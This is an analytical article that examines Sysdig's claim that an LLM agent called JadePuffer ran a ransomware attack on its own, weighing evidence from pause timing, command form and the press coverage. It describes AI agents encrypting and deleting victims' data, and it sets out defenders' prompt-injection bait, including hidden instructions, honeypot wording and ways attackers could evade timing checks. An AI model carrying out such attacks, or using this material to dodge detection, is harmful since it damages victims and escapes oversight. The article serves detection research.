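Clark interprets the change as an operator "investing in reusable infrastructure between campaigns" and writes that JadePuffer matured in a matter of days. The evidence for that is thin, because he doesn't say when ENCFORGE was built, and it could have existed in June without being used. ENCFORGE encrypts files on the machine where it runs. In June the attacker could log in to the victim's database but apparently never got through to the machine underneath, so ENCFORGE would have been useless there. Clark also writes that "the prior report" put the number of file types at about 140, but the published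 report of 1 July doesn't mention this ransomware. He may mean an internal draft.

The evidence suggests that an agent wrote the destructive code during the attack in June. ENCFORGE, whatever its origin, was already built and on the operator's server in July, and the agent's visible contribution was an attempt to deliver it.

### Looking for pauses

Morin's test for a person in the loop is whether the timeline contains "noticeable breaks". An agentic threat actor, she writes, "doesn't pause".

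The published gaps from June pass this test easily, since none of the four is longer than 19 seconds. The July gaps, which were 24, 43, 31, 22, 63 and 144 seconds long, are less clear. Morin doesn't say how long a gap has to be to count as a pause, and in 144 seconds a person could read an error, think about it and type a sentence or two of instructions.

The long gap could have occurred without a person's involvement. It came before the final script, which has about 70 lines, and a model needs longer to write 70 lines than 15. The script also waits five seconds at several points for its steps to finish. If the previous version did the same, part of the gap was the time it took to run. An observer on the target's side cannot distinguish these delays from a person's thinking time.

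Research on other kinds of agents shows that agents do pause. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of LLM agents that operate web browsers, found that they could be told apart mainly by how long they paused before acting and how much those pauses varied. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares the timing of six web agents and concludes that it depends more on how the developer designed the system than on the type of agent. AutoGen, a framework for building agents, had the longest gaps between actions, probably because it calls the LLM for every action. A harness that lets the model plan several actions at once would produce shorter gaps. A long gap could therefore reflect JadePuffer's harness as much as its operator. Sysdig also attributes a database intrusion in May to an agent, although the timeline of that intrusion contains a long gap too.

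*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) is the closest thing to a real test of Morin's idea. It studies a social network for AI agents to determine which agents were posting by themselves and which had people prompting them. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. A high value means irregular posting, which the study treats as a sign of human influence.

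The platform then shut down for 44 hours, and people had to log their agents in again afterwards, so agents with attentive owners should have returned first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. This is good evidence that timing can reveal human involvement on a social network.

It is much less clear that the method would work for an attack. Irregularly timed posts are suspicious because an agent that posts by itself can keep to a schedule, but an agent breaking into a server has no such schedule, since some steps take longer than others. By the same measure, the gaps in July were about three times as irregular as in June, but this could easily be because the attacker was writing longer scripts for a harder problem.

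Attackers can also alter their timing. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. Of the 12 possible traces they assess, they rate only continuous activity at an inhuman pace as low in value, because it is easy to mimic. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these ratings on real incidents. *Known By Their Actions* is a little more encouraging. Random delays badly reduced the accuracy of its method at first, but most of the accuracy returned after the researchers retrained it on delayed recordings. The retrained method relied more on what the agents did and on the variation in timing that remained. Nothing suggests that JadePuffer's operator added delays, and the operator had little need to, since nobody was stopping the attack.

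Human supervision is a more serious problem for Morin's test. A person might watch an agent work and interrupt only at a few important moments. This would leave long runs of quick payloads with an occasional longer gap, and a test based on a few fast sequences would miss the interruptions.

If a person stepped in, it was most likely just before the encryption or just before the deletion of whole databases. Clark doesn't say how long the attacker took before either, but he reports that two minutes passed between the first ransom note and the corrected one. A person could have read the note and asked for a change in that time, but other payloads may also have arrived between the two notes.

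### The missing timestamps

This evidence rests on very few observations. The June attack involved more than 600 payloads, but Clark publishes exact times for only five events, all within the same minute. He chose that minute because it was the best example, so it may not be typical. For the rest he gives only rough durations, such as about eight minutes for the checks on the database's container. He says the payloads arrived in "a compressed window" but doesn't say how long it was.

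If the published minute is typical, the 600 payloads can't have been sent in a very compressed period. The steps in the login repair were 13.5 seconds apart on average. At that rate, 600 payloads would take two and a quarter hours, and only about 130 would fit in the 30 minutes Morin estimates for the extortion part of the attack. The rest must have come at other times, perhaps in sessions weeks apart, or much faster. An agent can send several payloads at once, so a faster pace is possible, but then the login repair was one of the slower parts of the attack.

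Clark calls the volume and speed of activity "indirect" evidence. Sysdig could make it much stronger by publishing the arrival time of every payload, which would show how often the attacker stopped, for how long and before which steps, without revealing any code or identifying the victim. The company could also compare these times with recordings of known agents and known scripts on its own honeypots. Other researchers have already used response times to look for LLMs on honeypots. Since the attacker visited the same host at least twice, Sysdig could also check whether the opening payloads were identical, as they were each time Jiminez's attacker returned. Clark's summaries of the first commands in June and July are similar but not quite the same. If the full payloads confirmed this difference, it would count against a fixed script.

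Without that list, outsiders can confirm that the attacker worked quickly in two short stretches, one of 54 seconds and one of about five and a half minutes. They have to rely on Sysdig's statement that the rest of the attack had no revealing pauses.

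## Text planted for the attacker to read

Sysdig's best evidence against a fixed script doesn't depend on timing. The attacker acted on text that Sysdig had planted for it to read.

A scanner sends prewritten requests and searches the replies only for patterns, such as a version number or a string in the format of a cloud access key. An LLM agent's harness normally passes the whole reply to the model, so a defender who controls the reply can include a sentence for the model to read. If the attacker then does something that makes sense only if it understood the sentence, the attacker is unlikely to be a scanner.

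If the planted sentence contains a web address, a visit to that address does little to prove that the attacker understood the sentence, because many programs collect every address they find and try each one. A visit is stronger evidence if the sentence only describes the address in words, because a program that matches patterns will almost never work it out.

Planted text can contain instructions or only information. Security researchers call outside text that instructs a model prompt injection, and attackers often use it against other people's AI systems. A note about where a company keeps its backups is only information, but an intruder who could read it would probably look there.

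### What Sysdig disclosed about JadePuffer

Clark covers this evidence in two sentences of his first report. He writes that the LLM read "free-text context presented by the target" and took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text, and that this happened again in sessions weeks apart. He doesn't say what the text or the action was. His follow-up of 20 July adds no details and doesn't mention any response to planted text in July.

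Readers therefore can't judge the evidence for themselves. To do so, they would need to know:

- whether the text gave an order or offered information
- whether the action required understanding, or only an address or password that a program could have copied out of the text
- how long the attacker took to respond
- how often the attacker came across planted text and ignored it
- whether Sysdig changed the text between sessions

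The repetition is stronger evidence if the text changed between sessions. If an agent found a password in the text during the first session and the operator saved it, a script could have used the same password weeks later without reading anything. But if Sysdig had changed the password in the meantime and the attacker used the new one, someone or something must have read the text again.

Sysdig has good reasons to keep the wording secret. An operator who knows it can have the harness delete it, or tell the model to ignore it. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls deception a "depreciating asset" because each technique becomes less effective as it becomes public. JadePuffer's operator also returned to the same host within days of the first report, so publishing the text might have spoiled the trap just before Sysdig could use it again.

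But Sysdig could answer most of the questions above without publishing the text. It could also show the full recording to another security company in confidence. It published more about an intrusion that took place a few weeks earlier.

### The intrusion of 29 May

Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (2026), published on 4 June, describes an attack on a server running marimo, an open-source notebook for writing and running Python code. The attacker got in through a known flaw, escaped from the notebook's container to the underlying machine, and used an access token found on the server to copy passwords and keys from Kubernetes, the system that managed the containers. Sysdig had planted text in two places, so the server was presumably a decoy too.

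One piece of text, in an error message, contained a canary, a marker whose only purpose is to reveal whoever touches it. The canary referred to an address on the server, and the attacker sent a request to that address. Clark argues that a person would have skipped over the text. This is plausible because he describes it as a "correlation message". Services routinely attach such messages to errors so that engineers can trace the errors in the logs, and most people look at an error to find out what went wrong and ignore the tracing information.

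The other was an instruction in the terminal stream, the text that a server sends back as commands run. Sysdig wrapped it in escape sequences, codes that control things like colour and cursor position. A terminal applies these codes instead of displaying them, and Clark says the instruction was invisible. The attacker's software still sent the instruction back, so it must have been processing the raw stream rather than the text a person would see on a screen.

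A person would probably have missed both the error message, which was visible but dull, and the terminal instruction, which never appeared on screen. An intruder looking for undocumented addresses might still have studied the error message closely.

Neither response is conclusive evidence of an LLM. Clark doesn't quote the error message, so it is unclear whether the address appeared in full. If it did, a program that follows every link could have made the same request. The echoed instruction is even weaker evidence. It shows that software was reading the stream, but any program that copies captured output into a later message would send the instruction back without understanding it.

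The rest of the attack makes an agent more likely. Before sending any harmful code, the attacker tested the delivery method by sending "hello", then sent "hello" and "world" separately to confirm that they arrived in order. A careful programmer might do this while developing a tool, but would have little reason to repeat it during an attack. Clark also reports that the attacker chose each new way of gaining further access based on the result of the last one. He calls the commands "mechanically scripted, not typed", though that alone would fit a fixed script just as well.

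Outsiders can learn more from this case than from JadePuffer's because Clark says where the text was and how the attacker responded to it. The case also shows that Sysdig had made the general method public before the JadePuffer ransomware attack in late June. The JadePuffer attacker still acted on planted text, so the operator either hadn't heard of the method or had done too little to protect the agent from it.

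### Palisade's honeypot

The method was less than two years old at the time. In October 2024 Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, described a honeypot designed only to get AI agents to reveal themselves. At about the same time, Pasquini and other researchers independently developed decoys with planted text that made attacking agents sabotage their own work.

For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2025), Reworr and Volkov modified Cowrie, a honeypot that imitates a server reached through SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote machine. They ran it at 10 internet addresses in several countries, used domain names that suggested sensitive government systems, and got the servers listed on search engines that hackers use to find targets. They planted text in the message that greets each visitor, in the output of common commands and in some of the files.

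Before launching the honeypot, the researchers tested different wordings on their own hacking agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions worked less well than an "important message" asking it to do one small thing before continuing. Attempts to extract the system prompt succeeded less often, so the honeypot tried this only after an attacker had followed an earlier instruction.

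One planted message described a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. A script that tries passwords on thousands of machines will not supply that name by accident. An attacker that supplied it then received a request for a poem about its purpose on the server.

But a person could easily do this, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. Their GPT-4o agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read the text and type an answer. Most ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so speed alone could not separate agents from scripts. Reworr and Volkov therefore needed both tests, using the planted text to rule out scripts and the response time to rule out people.

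### Few agents among millions of visits

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and found eight possible agents. Reworr and Volkov describe two of these sessions, and in both the attacker followed the planted instruction. In the first, the attacker had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, right at the threshold, but did not reveal a system prompt. In the second, the attacker often took more than 10 seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a person, although they did not rule out a slow agent.

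The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, has figures up to December 2025, by which time the honeypot had recorded 16,629,593 interactions. It had found 14 "potential" agents, which had responded to planted text, and three of these were "confirmed" because they had also responded quickly enough. The count of 14 probably overstates the number of separate agents, since the dashboard lists 14 attempts from only seven addresses. Two of those addresses are almost identical and account for six of the attempts, so there may have been only six separate attackers.

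Palisade's honeypot helps with the JadePuffer case mainly by giving a rough estimate of how often scripts pass such a test by accident. Fewer than one interaction in a million triggered it, so even if every alarm was false, a script was very unlikely to pass. However, many bots may never have run the commands or opened the files that contained planted text. Bots that attack SSH servers also have no reason to act on stray sentences, whereas programs that explore websites often follow what they find there. The low rate of false alarms therefore may not apply to Sysdig's error message, or to JadePuffer, where the nature of the text is unknown.

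The honeypot provides much less information about how many agents it missed. The first 8.1 million interactions produced eight potential agents, and the next 8.5 million produced only six. People with capable agents may have had better targets than a weakly protected SSH server, or more agents may have come and ignored the planted text. The totals are consistent with either explanation. By August 2026 Sysdig was tracking more than 100 attackers that it classed as agentic, so either agents had become much more common or Sysdig was using a broader test.

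### Would JadePuffer pass the timing test?

By Palisade's standard, JadePuffer would be a potential agent but not a confirmed one. Even the quickest step in its login repair took 11 seconds, and the gaps in July were longer. On timing alone, it looks more like the session Reworr and Volkov attributed to a person than the one they attributed to an agent.

This is more a limitation of the threshold than evidence about JadePuffer. The 1.7 seconds came from agents running one model and issuing short commands, whereas JadePuffer's attacker was sending whole programs, which take longer to write and run. It is fairer to compare the attacker's time with the time a person would need to do the same work. Someone could type "Washington" within ten seconds but would need far longer to write a program.

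By the same reasoning, the attacker in Palisade's slow session may have been an agent after all. Gaps of more than 10 seconds were normal for JadePuffer in June, and many models now spend time reasoning before they act. Investigators who used a fixed threshold would have to reset it for each new model, harness and kind of task.

The most useful measurement for planted text would be how long the attacker took to act on the text after receiving it. Sysdig has not published this for JadePuffer or for the intrusion in May. The 31-second repair can't be used instead, because nothing suggests that it was a response to planted text.

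### Models that resist, and other kinds of bait

Planted instructions may work less well in future. Pasquini and colleagues, who include Palisade's Reworr, note that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injected instructions. Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. In a test that Pasquini and colleagues cite, a hacking agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when given a list of clues, and 19% of the time without it.

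The planted text may itself be such a clue. Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026), who present the *Honeyval* framework for testing decoys against AI attackers, warn that adapting a decoy to one type of attacker can make it less realistic and so easier to detect. A message asking an AI to run a strange command is a good test of an unsuspecting agent, but it is also a sign that the server is a trap.

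Planted text still worked in the summer of 2026, though. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) covers tests by Tracebit, a company that sells decoy files and credentials. Tracebit added text meant to disrupt any AI agent that read it, and found this very effective at stopping agents from taking over a whole environment. Tracebit has an obvious interest in that result, and text that stops an agent doesn't have to be subtle. But the result suggests that agents were still far from fully resistant to planted text.

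Defenders can also plant offers of help instead of orders, since an agent trained to reject orders from strangers may still accept help. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes Agent Provocateur, a decoy web service that greets visiting agents and offers to help them reach their objectives. The service appears to have a model behind it but doesn't, and it raises an alert when an agent starts talking to it. Pasquini and colleagues describe traps that identify the attacker's model without any injected instructions.

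Training an agent to resist information is harder than training it to resist orders, because an agent needs to use what its target returns in order to attack it. Clark's phrase "free-text context" suggests that JadePuffer's attacker may have responded to information, but the phrase is too vague to be sure. If it did, that would be less surprising from a modern model than obeying orders, and less distinctive of an AI, because a person would use helpful information too.

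A 2026 honeypot study shows how ambiguous this kind of bait can be. Mario Candela used Beelzebub, an open-source honeypot framework, to set up a decoy website and planted fake credentials and instructions for AI agents in its pages. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site that collects articles for programmers, the decoy received 58 requests in 19 minutes from a single exit node of Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. The visitor extracted the fake credentials from HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that browsers don't display. The visitor also switched between several tools, changed strategy partway through and worked in bursts with a "sawtooth" rhythm.

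The summary attributes this behaviour to an LLM agent on weaker evidence than Palisade's. It does not list obeying a planted instruction among the signs. A person who opened the page's source code would have seen the credentials, and a script that searches for passwords could also have found them. The different tools may even have belonged to different visitors, because many people can use the same Tor exit node at once. The average pace of one request every 20 seconds is slow for a scanner, but a person could send simple requests that quickly.

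### Who or what was reading

If an intruder follows planted text that only an AI would follow, that is good evidence of an AI, but such text is hard to write. If it is plainly addressed to an LLM, a person who notices it will realise that the server is a decoy. Most people would then leave, though a curious one might play along, as Palisade's slow visitor may have done. If the text looks like ordinary information, a person has no reason to suspect it and may follow it as readily as an agent would.

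Curiosity is a poor explanation for the JadePuffer operator's responses to the planted text. The operator responded in sessions weeks apart and then attacked the same host again in July, which is strange behaviour for someone who had recognised a trap. Sysdig had also hidden the text, though whether a person would have seen it depends on what the operator's tools displayed.

A person could also have acted on the text without noticing it, by pasting the server's output into a coding assistant and sending whatever payload it returned. Planted text cannot rule this out, so Sysdig has to rely on the speed and number of the payloads.

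A mostly fixed script could also contain one step that calls an LLM, for example to read stolen files and pick out the valuable ones. The script would respond to text planted in those files but otherwise follow its program. To rule this out, Sysdig would need responses to text planted at several stages of the attack, and Clark doesn't say at which stages the responses came.

Planted text is weakest as evidence of whether a person was supervising the agent, because an agent reads the same output whether or not somebody is watching. A sufficiently odd response could still be informative. A supervisor would probably have questioned a request that did nothing to advance the attack, and would have been even more likely to notice when it happened again weeks later. But a supervisor would have seen nothing wrong with the agent trying a password it had found in a note.

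## The form of the commands: the May 2026 database intrusion

Sysdig explains its reasoning most fully for an earlier intrusion, on 10 May, the first in which it believed it had caught an AI agent at work. Clark (2026) describes the case in *AI agent at the wheel*. The attacker stole data from a database, and the case involved no ransomware and, as far as anyone has said, no planted text. Clark bases his conclusion mainly on the form of the commands.

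The attacker broke into a server running marimo, the same notebook software as in the 29 May intrusion, and collected access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. About an hour later, the attacker used one of those keys to fetch an SSH private key from the AWS service that stores customers' secrets. The attacker then used the SSH key to log in eight times within 113 seconds to a bastion, the gateway server to a private network, and copied data from a PostgreSQL database behind it.

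Clark quotes activity from the notebook, the AWS account and the bastion. Sysdig could record all three, so it probably owned them, and the whole route was presumably a decoy.

Clark takes it for granted that the attack was automated. Ordinary scripts can also work fast and send their traffic through many addresses, so he asks whether someone wrote the script before the session or an LLM composed it live. This leaves out the possibility of a person composing live with a coding assistant. He finds four signs of live composition, nearly all of them on the bastion.

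### The guessed tables

At 19:31:53 the attacker requested a list of the database's tables. Eight seconds later the attacker requested the contents of the credential table, and 22 seconds after that copied six tables at once: api_key, credential, user, variable, flow and message.

Clark thinks these names were guesses. Nothing on the bastion identified the application that used the database. The names resemble those in Langflow's own database, although he says no Langflow release has a credential table. He argues that nobody would put such a list in a tested script, but an LLM with a general idea of what AI applications store might well produce it.

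Langflow's *Memory management options*, which covers version 1.9, has close matches for the other five names but none for credential. The *v1.3.0 Migration Guide* for Flowise, a similar tool, introduces "Credentials" as a way to keep other services' API keys in the database. A table list for Flowise includes credential, variable and user, but its tables for flows and messages have different names. The attacker's six names therefore fit neither product exactly. An LLM could easily have mixed the two up, but a person who attacks both could have done the same, and the author of a script for several products would combine their table names on purpose.

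A bigger problem for Clark's argument is that the attacker had just asked for a list of tables and had no need to guess if the list came back. Clark reports that the attacker obtained the database's schema (its structure) and "landed on a credential table", which suggests that the list came back and the table existed. Picking out the interesting tables within 30 seconds would still suggest that something was reading the output, but a script that searches for words like "credential" could also do this.

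However, the listing query would have failed as Clark prints it, because the command line would strip a pair of quotation marks that PostgreSQL needs. Sysdig may have introduced the mistake when preparing the text. If the mistake was the attacker's, the names really were guesses, but the attacker carried on without correcting a simple error, as a fixed script would.

### The Chinese comment

At 19:31:40 the attacker sent a block of commands that searched for credential files. The block began with a comment in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do". The commands below it were in English, as shell commands are everywhere, so the mixture of languages means little.

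Clark argues that a prepared script has no inner monologue. He concedes that a person at a terminal could leave such a comment, but says they could not do so while logging in from six internet addresses at a "sub-second" pace. That pace is wrong by his own account, which also gives a rate of one block every 10 seconds. The five blocks with published times were 8 to 22 seconds apart, similar to the gaps between steps in JadePuffer's login repair.

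The six addresses are also weaker evidence than they look. Clark attributes them to Cloudflare Workers, a service for running small programs on Cloudflare's network. But the ones he prints all begin with 104.28, and in *Changes to Cloudflare Infrastructure IPs*, Chávez (2021) forwarded a notice from Cloudflare telling customers it would reuse that range for its web gateway and its WARP VPN. Majkowski writes in *Cloudflare servers don't own IPs anymore* that Cloudflare chooses the address a WARP user's traffic comes from, so an attacker using WARP might have changed address without doing anything. This is only a possibility, since Majkowski doesn't say how often one user's address changes and Cloudflare may have rearranged the range since 2021. But even if Clark is right about Workers, a person can send commands through them as easily as an agent can.

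The comment's wording is more useful. "What else" refers to things already done, which is natural during an attack but slightly odd in a script written beforehand. Still, a programmer might use it as a heading for a few last checks.

### Commands for a machine to read

Clark's third sign is that the commands produced output suited to a program rather than a person:

- The attacker printed a line of dashes between the results of separate checks.
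- The last database command combined six queries in one call.
- Two commands limited their output, to 30 and 40 lines.
- The attacker switched off the pager, which shows long results one screen at a time.
- Many commands discarded their error messages.

An LLM receives all the results as one block of text, so separators help it tell them apart. It can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, which is a reason to keep the output short. Clark concedes that a well-made human script could have any one of these features, but he argues that a person wouldn't need the separators, because a terminal shows a prompt between commands. However, each login here ran a whole block of commands with no prompts in between, so a person reading the results would have wanted separators too.

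Clark is also wrong that the attacker discarded errors on every command. Two of the three database commands he quotes returned errors along with the results. This doesn't weaken his argument much, because an agent needs to see failures to react to them.

The line limits are the most informative feature of the commands. The attacker limited the first look at the credential table, then copied the table without a limit. A thief normally wants all the data, and a script that saves its results has no reason to stop after 40 lines of credentials, so the limit suggests that someone or something meant to read the first result before deciding what to take.

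In his report on the 29 May intrusion, Clark calls the separators a convention that Sysdig has catalogued across other LLM-driven operators. He gives no figures for how often those operators, or human attackers, use them. The argument would also be circular if Sysdig had used separators to identify those operators as LLM-driven.

### Values carried from one step to the next

The attacker took the database password from a file printed 13 seconds earlier. On AWS, the attacker asked for a list of stored secrets and 20 seconds later requested the one that held the SSH key. These steps rule out a script that sends the same fixed text to every victim, because the values existed only in the victim's replies. The eight sessions also can't all have run at the same time, although Clark writes that they ran "in parallel", because the attacker needed the result of one session for the next.

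He concedes that a script could extract such values with enough code. The password file would require little, because its format is standard. PostgreSQL's command-line program normally reads that file automatically, so an experienced author could have skipped the step. An LLM might supply the password again unnecessarily because it was using whatever text was in its context, but so might a person in a hurry.

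The attacker's behaviour on AWS looks less like that of an agent reading replies carefully. Clark counts 12 "redundant" requests for secrets in 22 seconds, across 11 addresses. An agent that had read the first successful reply would not have needed to send the other requests. A harness that automatically repeats requests could explain them, but so could an ordinary script.

### What the combination adds

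Clark relies on the four signs appearing together within 113 seconds. A person might leave the comment, and a script might extract the password, but he thinks neither a careful script nor a person at a keyboard explains all four signs.

Together, the signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because several have a common cause. If an LLM wrote the commands, that alone could explain the comment, the separators, the limits and the odd mixture of table names. But the LLM could have written them before the attack. Sysdig has described attackers who got LLMs to write exploit code for flaws in five applications and then used it almost unchanged. Only the values carried between steps, and perhaps the choice of tables, help show when the commands were written.

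Clark also does not rule out a person using a coding assistant. Eight logins in 113 seconds is about one every 16 seconds. Such a person could just manage that pace for two minutes, but hardly for JadePuffer's 600 payloads.

Clark points out that prepared scripts repeat the same commands from one target to the next, including any typing errors, while an agent's commands vary. But he presents only one attack, so readers can't compare commands across attacks.

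### The gap before the stolen keys were used

Clark's timeline puts the first use of a stolen AWS key at 19:26:31, 48 minutes after the notebook session ended, but in the text below it he describes a "four-minute gap" between the theft of the keys and that first use. The two figures can't both be right. The attacker started collecting keys at 18:24:14, 62 minutes before using one. The four-minute gap was probably between that first use and the next stage, because the first login to the bastion came 3 minutes and 59 seconds after the first use of the AWS key.

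Clark also understates the attack's total length. He says it took under an hour, but the times in his own table add up to 68 minutes and 39 seconds, which agrees with the "little over an hour" reported by The Hacker News. *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) repeats Clark's claim.

Clark attributes the gap to the attacker moving the stolen values from one set of tools to another. A person may well have done this. The traffic also moved during the gap, from an address in Indonesia to Cloudflare's network. Under Morin's later test, noticeable breaks point to a person, and 48 minutes would surely count. Perhaps someone collected keys from several servers, looked through them and gave a promising one to an agent. But a program that queued the keys and tried them later would have left the same gap. A person could also have stepped in during the shorter wait before the bastion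 login, when the attacker already had the SSH key.

None of this contradicts Clark's original claim, which limited the agent to the "post-exploitation phase", the steps after the break-in. Most of his evidence comes from the last two minutes. In June he also attributed the use of the AWS keys to an LLM harness, although the evidence for that stage is thinner. Alger goes much further and reports that AI drove the attack entirely.

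### From "post-exploitation" to "end-to-end"

In the JadePuffer report, Clark makes the larger claim that an LLM drove the operation "end-to-end". Some of the signs from May recur. The May commands included a single planning comment, while the JadePuffer payloads have a running commentary, this time in English. The output is still suited to a machine, although Clark no longer uses this as evidence. One June payload saved a stolen credentials file in full but printed only its first 3,000 characters. The final July script, which Clark reproduces in full, separates results with lines of dashes, shows only the last few lines of logs and discards some errors.

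That script also contains the exact names of the application's container and software image on the Langflow host. The attacker must have learned these names from the host, either minutes earlier or on a previous visit. If it was minutes earlier, the names are as good an example of live composition as the database password in May.

The JadePuffer reports contain nothing quite like the guessed tables. JadePuffer's guesses were mostly default addresses, passwords and keys, which any script might include. A more serious difference is that JadePuffer's trail of credentials is incomplete. In May, Sysdig could follow the credentials from the notebook to AWS, the bastion and the database. In June, it did not trace the root password, which the operator may have supplied.

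On the other hand, the report on the 10 May intrusion describes no repaired failures and no response to planted text, so the evidence that an agent was at work after the break-in is better for JadePuffer. But all four of Clark's lines of evidence concern that later part of the attack, as they did in May, so they can't by themselves justify the claim that an agent ran the attack "end-to-end".

The way the payloads arrived gives the wider claim some support. In May the attacker switched tools and networks partway through, whereas every JadePuffer payload came through the same Langflow flaw. The June record therefore shows no obvious switch from a person's tools to an agent's, and one system may have been operating from the first command. This doesn't establish who or what found the server and chose the flaw. Sysdig wrote in a later overview that the agent "found a year-old vulnerability" in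 Langflow, but has published no evidence of how the attacker found it.

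## What a human did, and what "no human steered it" can mean

Clark gave his fullest account of the person behind the attack in an interview with CyberScoop on 6 July, five days after his first report. He said a person "set up and pointed the operation", provided the control and staging servers, and chose a victim. In the same interview, he repeated that the attack was "driven end-to-end by the model's own decision-making". He evidently sees no conflict between these statements, but whether they conflict depends on which decisions count as part of the attack.

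Clark doesn't explain how he knows what the person did. Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions, and his report contains no evidence of anyone renting a server or picking a target. He probably inferred it, since somebody had to pay for the servers, write the instructions and start the agent. That inference is sound for the servers but weaker for the choice of victim, because an operator could tell an agent to find its own targets.

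Some indirect evidence supports what he says about the victim. On the Microsoft podcast, Clark said the database server belonged to a third party. If the Langflow host was a decoy, as seems likely, it would not have contained the address of a stranger's server, so the attacker must have brought the address from elsewhere. The operator's instructions are the obvious source, though an earlier scan by a script or an agent could also have found it.

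### The database password

The password's origin matters because the attacker needed little else to destroy the data. The payload that encrypted the Nacos settings logged in to the exposed database server as root. Clark doesn't report that anything stolen from the Langflow host helped with that login, so the earlier stages may have given the attacker only a machine to attack from.

Clark says the password's origin is unknown. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained it "through a prior compromise". That wording is the reporter's own, though Clark may have suggested something similar in the interview. TechCrunch then attributed the inference to Clark, in a passage reprinted in HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*.

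Later accounts treated the inference as a finding and sometimes confused the two break-ins. *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered* (McCann, 2026) attributes the claim of an earlier compromise to "the researchers" and concludes that the AI did not acquire "its initial access". But the attacker gained initial access through the Langflow flaw, which requires no password. The technology site Silicon Canals makes the same mistake when it says the credentials "got the agent through the door".

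The simplest explanation is that the operator supplied the password, but Sysdig's recording doesn't show this or how the operator got it. A person may well have stolen it in an earlier attack. The operator could also have bought it, found it in leaked data or guessed it. An agent might instead have stolen it from another machine, or in a session that Sysdig didn't record, in which case nobody needed to supply it.

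Clark told CyberScoop that the "skill floor" for ransomware had dropped to the cost of running an agent. That claim needs qualifying if the operator supplied the root password to the production database. Getting such a password can be one of the harder parts of an attack, and someone may have done that work, or paid for it, before the agent started.

### How the claim grew in the press

Reporters described the missing human in several ways that sound alike but rule out different things:

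- "No human at the keyboard" means that nobody typed or sent the individual commands.
- "No human intervention" means that nobody stepped in after the agent started.
- "No human oversight" means that nobody was even watching.
- "No human involvement" means that nobody did anything, including setting up the attack.

Sysdig has good evidence for the first, some for the second and none for the third, and Clark has contradicted the fourth. "No human steered it" is more ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody chose the individual steps, which Sysdig claims, or that nobody chose the aim and the victim, which Clark denies.

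Early coverage stayed fairly close to Sysdig's report. On 3 July, The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) used "no human at the keyboard" in its headline and mentioned that Sysdig could not explain the root password. Two days later, The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026) used "fully autonomous" in its headline, but stated more narrowly below it that no human was "directly steering the attack".

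By 6 July the claim had grown stronger. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) credited the agent with planning the entire operation as well as executing it, although Sysdig has no record of anything before the first payload. Outlook Business' *AI agent pulls off full ransomware attack without human help* went furthest, saying the attack took place "without human involvement at any stage".

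Some of this comes from Sysdig's own wording. Clark calls the campaign "fully automated" and uses "operator" in two ways. He introduces JadePuffer as an operator, then concludes that an autonomous agent was driving the attack "rather than a human operator". A reader could easily think no person was involved at all. In his July follow-up, Clark says "the operator" checked whether a download arrived and changed how the scripts were delivered, the kind of technical steps he otherwise attributes to the agent. This is probably loose writing, but it makes it harder to tell which actions he thinks a person took.

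TechCrunch corrected the coverage after Clark's interview. In the passage HSToday reprints, it says the phrases "without any human oversight" and "no human at the keyboard" are not "quite the full picture", and lists what Clark said the person had done. It adds that "none of this contradicts Sysdig's original claim". This is TechCrunch's judgement, not a statement from Sysdig, though Clark's interview suggests he would agree.

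TechCrunch is right if the claim is that an agent carried out the technical work, but too generous if the claim is Clark's, that an LLM drove "a complete extortion operation" from end to end. His "end-to-end" covers only the part from the first payload to the last deletion. Extortion also includes choosing a victim, finding a way in, and collecting the money. Clark attributes the choice of victim to a person, doesn't know who obtained the database password, and saw no sign of a payment.

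The correction also went too far in places. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* said that the ransomware "still needed a human in the loop". That phrase normally refers to a person who approves or chooses actions while a system is running, but Clark described only someone who prepared and started the attack. McCann writes that the agent finished with "minimal further intervention", which implies that there was some, though Clark hadn't said so.

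Many outlets missed or ignored the correction. On 14 July, Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026) still had the stronger claim in its headline, although its text gives one of the more accurate descriptions, with no human "directing individual steps once the attack was underway". Three days later, Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) described an attack "without a single human directing it".

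The claim that the attack had no human oversight was still circulating in August. Cybercrime Magazine's *AI Agent Carried Out A Ransomware Attack Without Any Human Oversight* (2026) credits it to The Independent. The magazine's guest expert, Heather Engel, said that the agent "was given a target" and then acted with "zero human intervention from start to finish". These two statements are consistent only if "start" means the moment the agent began work.

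Anthropic had made a more careful claim about an AI-run espionage campaign the year before. Smith (2025) reports in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’* that the company described the campaign as running "without substantial human intervention", which leaves room for a person to have made some decisions.

### The critics

Walton, the Expel analyst, objected on the day of Clark's interview. In comments that Scholes quotes, he says the LLM was "directed by a human operator", apparently an unskilled one. He worries that people will blame the AI rather than the criminal, who can be held accountable, and that they will fear attacks in which software picks its own victims.

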